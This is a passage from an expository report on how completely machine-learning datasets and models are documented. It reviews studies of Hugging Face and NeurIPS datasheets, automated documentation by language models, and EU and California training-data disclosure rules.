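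Yang and colleagues used a program that checked whether anything was written under the template's headings, so a section with one vague sentence counted as filled in. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) looked for specific facts and found much less. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, they checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories, for 39 pieces of information. Very few pages had more than half of them.

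| Information | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| Tasks the dataset has already served for | 95% |
| Number of examples | 90% |
| License or terms of use | 79% |
| How the makers sampled, cleaned or labeled the data | 39% |
| When they collected it | 19% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| List of corrections | 0% |

Of the 38 datasets about people, only two had any information about consent. The scores are somewhat harsh, because a few of the 39 items are not really essential and the missing facts may appear in a paper. But someone who relies on the download page won't see those facts.

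Rondina and colleagues attribute large differences in documentation between sites to the fields that each site provides. Every page on OpenML and the UCI repository had license information, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. Recommended training and test splits appeared on 92% of Hugging Face's pages, but on no more than 12% of the pages at any other site. If Rondina and colleagues are right, a site could get more people to record known errors just by adding a field for them.

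Dataset documentation can be wrong even when it has been filled in. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the licenses of more than 1,800 text datasets and found that, on widely used hosting sites, licenses were missing more than 70% of the time and error rates were above 50%.

The same sections were still sparse in 2025. That August, Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (*AdaQE-CG*, 2026) collected 6,481 Hugging Face dataset cards, all for datasets linked to a research paper. Technical descriptions were the most complete, while sections on privacy, legal and ethical matters, and limitations were less complete. Cards for datasets with crowdsourced annotations tended to be less complete (a correlation of −0.38), although users of these datasets have particular reason to want details about the annotators.

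Model documentation has similar gaps. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found a descriptive card for 67% of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The cards tended to get shorter and rely more on templates as developers adapted one another's models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) reports an average completeness score of 54 out of 100 for 97,940 inventories generated from model pages.

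### Papers at a conference that asks for documentation

NeurIPS created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 and has required documentation from the start. *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) assessed 60 of the track's datasets, the last 30 with a finished set of 18 criteria. The best of those 30 met the minimum standard on 86% of the criteria and the worst on 39%. The documentation for all 30 explained the dataset's purpose, and 93% of the ratings for collection, processing and annotation were passes.

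No dataset passed either of two criteria: measuring the environmental impact of making it, and discussing how its authors' backgrounds affected their choices. A dataset that lacks both can score at most 16 out of 18, or 89%, though not everyone would call it badly documented for that reason.

Although NeurIPS added requirements each year, the median share of criteria met fell from 78% in 2021 to 61% in 2023. Eight of the ten datasets from 2021 had a datasheet or similar document, compared with five of the ten from 2023, a drop that could easily be chance. These figures are no evidence that stricter rules improved documentation. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* adds that the origin of the track's datasets is often unclear because their makers describe filtering and curation ambiguously.

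NeurIPS authors nevertheless report more than authors in data journals, which publish descriptions of scientific datasets. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compares the journals with 232 NeurIPS dataset papers. Limits on how far the data generalizes appeared in 65% of the NeurIPS papers and 8% of the journal papers. Among papers on language datasets, 72% of those from NeurIPS and 17% of those from the journals described the context of the speech. The conference's rules may explain part of the difference. Its authors also expect others to train models on their data, which many journal authors may not.

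Compliance is nearly universal when software helps generate the documentation. *Croissant Baker* reports that 426 of the 497 papers accepted to the NeurIPS track in 2025 (85.7%) had a retrievable file in Croissant, the machine-readable format. Among papers with a public dataset address, 423 of 425 had one. But hosting sites such as Hugging Face generate the structural part of these files automatically, so the figure is little evidence of what authors wrote.

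Arda and colleagues checked 602 dataset papers against Croissant's 30 fields. On average, the papers had information for 64% of the fields. More than 90% of the papers discussed limitations, but fewer than 25% gave the collection period or explained what was missing from the data. A language model produced most of these counts without human review, so they are approximate. Even so, many dataset makers seem to describe limitations in their papers but not copy the warnings to the download page.

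### Evidence that it helps

These studies count what people wrote. None compares models built with and without a datasheet, so none shows that documentation improves a trained model.

There is a little evidence that datasheets help the people who use them. In 2021 Karen Boyd reported that they helped machine-learning engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data. An engineer who notices a problem may still lack the time or authority to act on it. The data cascades that Sambasivan and colleagues traced to poor documentation are good evidence that missing records can cause harm, but not that a datasheet would have prevented the harm.

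The popularity of documented datasets on Hugging Face is weaker evidence that documentation helps. Good dataset cards may attract users, but the makers of a popular dataset also have a reason to write a good card, and well-funded teams may produce both good cards and popular datasets.

Some details, such as the level of agreement required between annotators, are clearly worth recording in any format. That level strongly affected scores when Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set, and a user who doesn't know it can't tell how much of a score reflects easy images. This doesn't show that the other questions on a long documentation form are worth answering.

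The work that documentation creates is easier to see than its benefits. Bhardwaj and colleagues took about an hour to review one dataset's documentation, and sometimes as long as two. At an hour each, reviewing all 987 submissions to the 2023 track once would have taken nearly 1,000 hours. In a survey that Arda and colleagues cite, 16% of authors in the 2025 track reported difficulty submitting, mainly with hosting the data and generating Croissant files.

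### Automatic documentation

Language models can do some of this work. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems that read a dataset paper and fill in the 30 Croissant fields. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper at once, scored 0.709 out of 1. When the paper had the information for the responsible-AI fields, it left only 2.4% of them blank. Four systems that used the same model but split the job into steps left 11% to 15% blank, often because they put the information in the wrong field.

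The 0.709 score includes partial credit and depends on a language model's grading, so it isn't the share of correct entries. The grader matched human ratings in 71.5% of a set of difficult cases and was usually too lenient when it didn't. The reference answers began as drafts from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the scoring may favor related models. Stronger models released since then should find more of the information in the papers.

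In the 102 papers that people checked, 27.7% of the fields had no documented value, and the share was 35.6% for the responsible-AI fields. Better models can't fill these gaps, because the right entry for an undocumented field is a blank.

The toxicity dataset from the datasheet example shows why. Its three annotators cast 30,000 votes on 10,000 comments, and the majority labeled 2,400 comments toxic. If the team had kept only the majority labels, those labels would be the same whether every vote was unanimous, giving a Krippendorff's alpha of 1, or every comment split two to one, giving 2 × 2,400 + 7,600 = 12,400 toxic votes and an alpha of −0.37. No program could therefore recover the actual alpha of 0.525 from the labels. New annotators could relabel the comments, but that would measure only the new annotators' agreement. The HelpSteer2 team could publish individual scores later only because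 it had kept them.

Consent is even harder to reconstruct. In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) examined the documentation of 114 datasets containing human voices. Few included any information about consent, privacy or harmful content. Dataset makers who recruited people directly or through crowdsourcing were more likely to cover these topics than those who scraped recordings from the web. Scrapers may never have contacted the speakers, so there may be no consent record for a program to find.

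The *AdaQE-CG* system fills in documentation cards by first searching a paper and its web page, then completing any empty fields with information from the cards of similar datasets or models. In one published example, it entered an MIT license for a model and marked the entry as drawn from other cards. The license may be correct, but the licenses of similar models are not evidence that it is. If it is wrong, a user who relied on it could violate the model's actual license.

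Language models can rate such guesses highly. Two models gave the system's dataset cards 4.47 and 4.48 out of 5, and both gave 4.31 to cards prepared by human annotators. One of the two models had written the system's cards. Two groups of students instead preferred the human cards, by 3.59 to 3.34 and by 3.70 to 2.74.

Comparing several models' drafts doesn't solve this either. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had three language models write drafts from the same sources and found that the drafts were very similar in fields such as ethical considerations. They attribute this mostly to a lack of information in the sources, which left all three models little to write. They also report a trade-off between filling more fields and staying faithful to the source.

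### What is compulsory

The NeurIPS conference now requires responsible-AI fields, but *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) reports that LREC, a conference on language resources, had not yet required structured datasheets or standard metadata.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to manage how they collect, label and clean data. They must also look for biases and gaps, and use datasets that are "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The Act's annex on technical records mentions datasheets that describe the data's origin and labeling. Developers must keep these records for regulators but don't have to publish them. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

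Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which include most large language models, to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. The template covers the main public datasets, the most heavily scraped websites, and the use of licensed, user and model-generated data. The requirement has applied to new models released in the EU since August 2, 2025, and developers of models released before then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for violations since August 2, 2026.

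California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released since January 2022 and offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the data's sources, approximate size, label types and any cleaning, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. In late December 2025, xAI challenged the law in federal court, arguing among other things that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

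These public summaries could help a writer find out whether a developer used their website. They are much less useful for judging label quality, since neither law requires the summary to include an error rate, a measure of agreement between annotators, or the instructions annotators were given. A developer could comply fully and still leave out most of the details that Geiger and colleagues looked for.

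Voluntary disclosure varies widely. Olmo 3's training data is fully public, but many companies keep even their data preparation methods secret, and major developers rarely report their annotators' backgrounds.

### Burden, secrecy and box-ticking

Documentation is a burden, particularly for a small team, but much of that burden comes from writing it late. Recording the number of annotators takes a minute during a project but may be impossible three years later. A short form covering annotators, agreement, error rate and known gaps would probably get more useful answers than one with dozens of questions.

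Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to some disclosures than to others. A full list of sources could help a competitor copy an expensive corpus, but an error rate from a sample of 500 labels would reveal very little about how to build one. Developers can show sensitive details to a regulator in confidence, an arrangement the EU uses for high-risk systems, but outside researchers then can't check them.

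Companies also worry that a frank answer could be used against them in court. A developer who writes that a dataset contains copyrighted books or private photographs has given a potential plaintiff evidence. Companies therefore have a good reason to stay vague, and voluntary forms will tend to be least informative where the legal risk is greatest. The public still has reason not to accept vague answers, because the people whose work or pictures are in the data may have no other way to find out.

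The best-supported objection to documentation is that it can become box-ticking. Dataset makers can satisfy a check for missing fields with empty phrases, and Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that even their own detailed criteria could encourage box-ticking. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* criticizes existing conference policies for concentrating on descriptive metadata. One response is to ask for evidence as well as statements. Hutiri and colleagues give a plain "yes" to a document that mentions voluntary consent, and a higher mark to one that includes the message participants received. Readers can then examine the message and judge whether consent was freely given, which neither mark guarantees.
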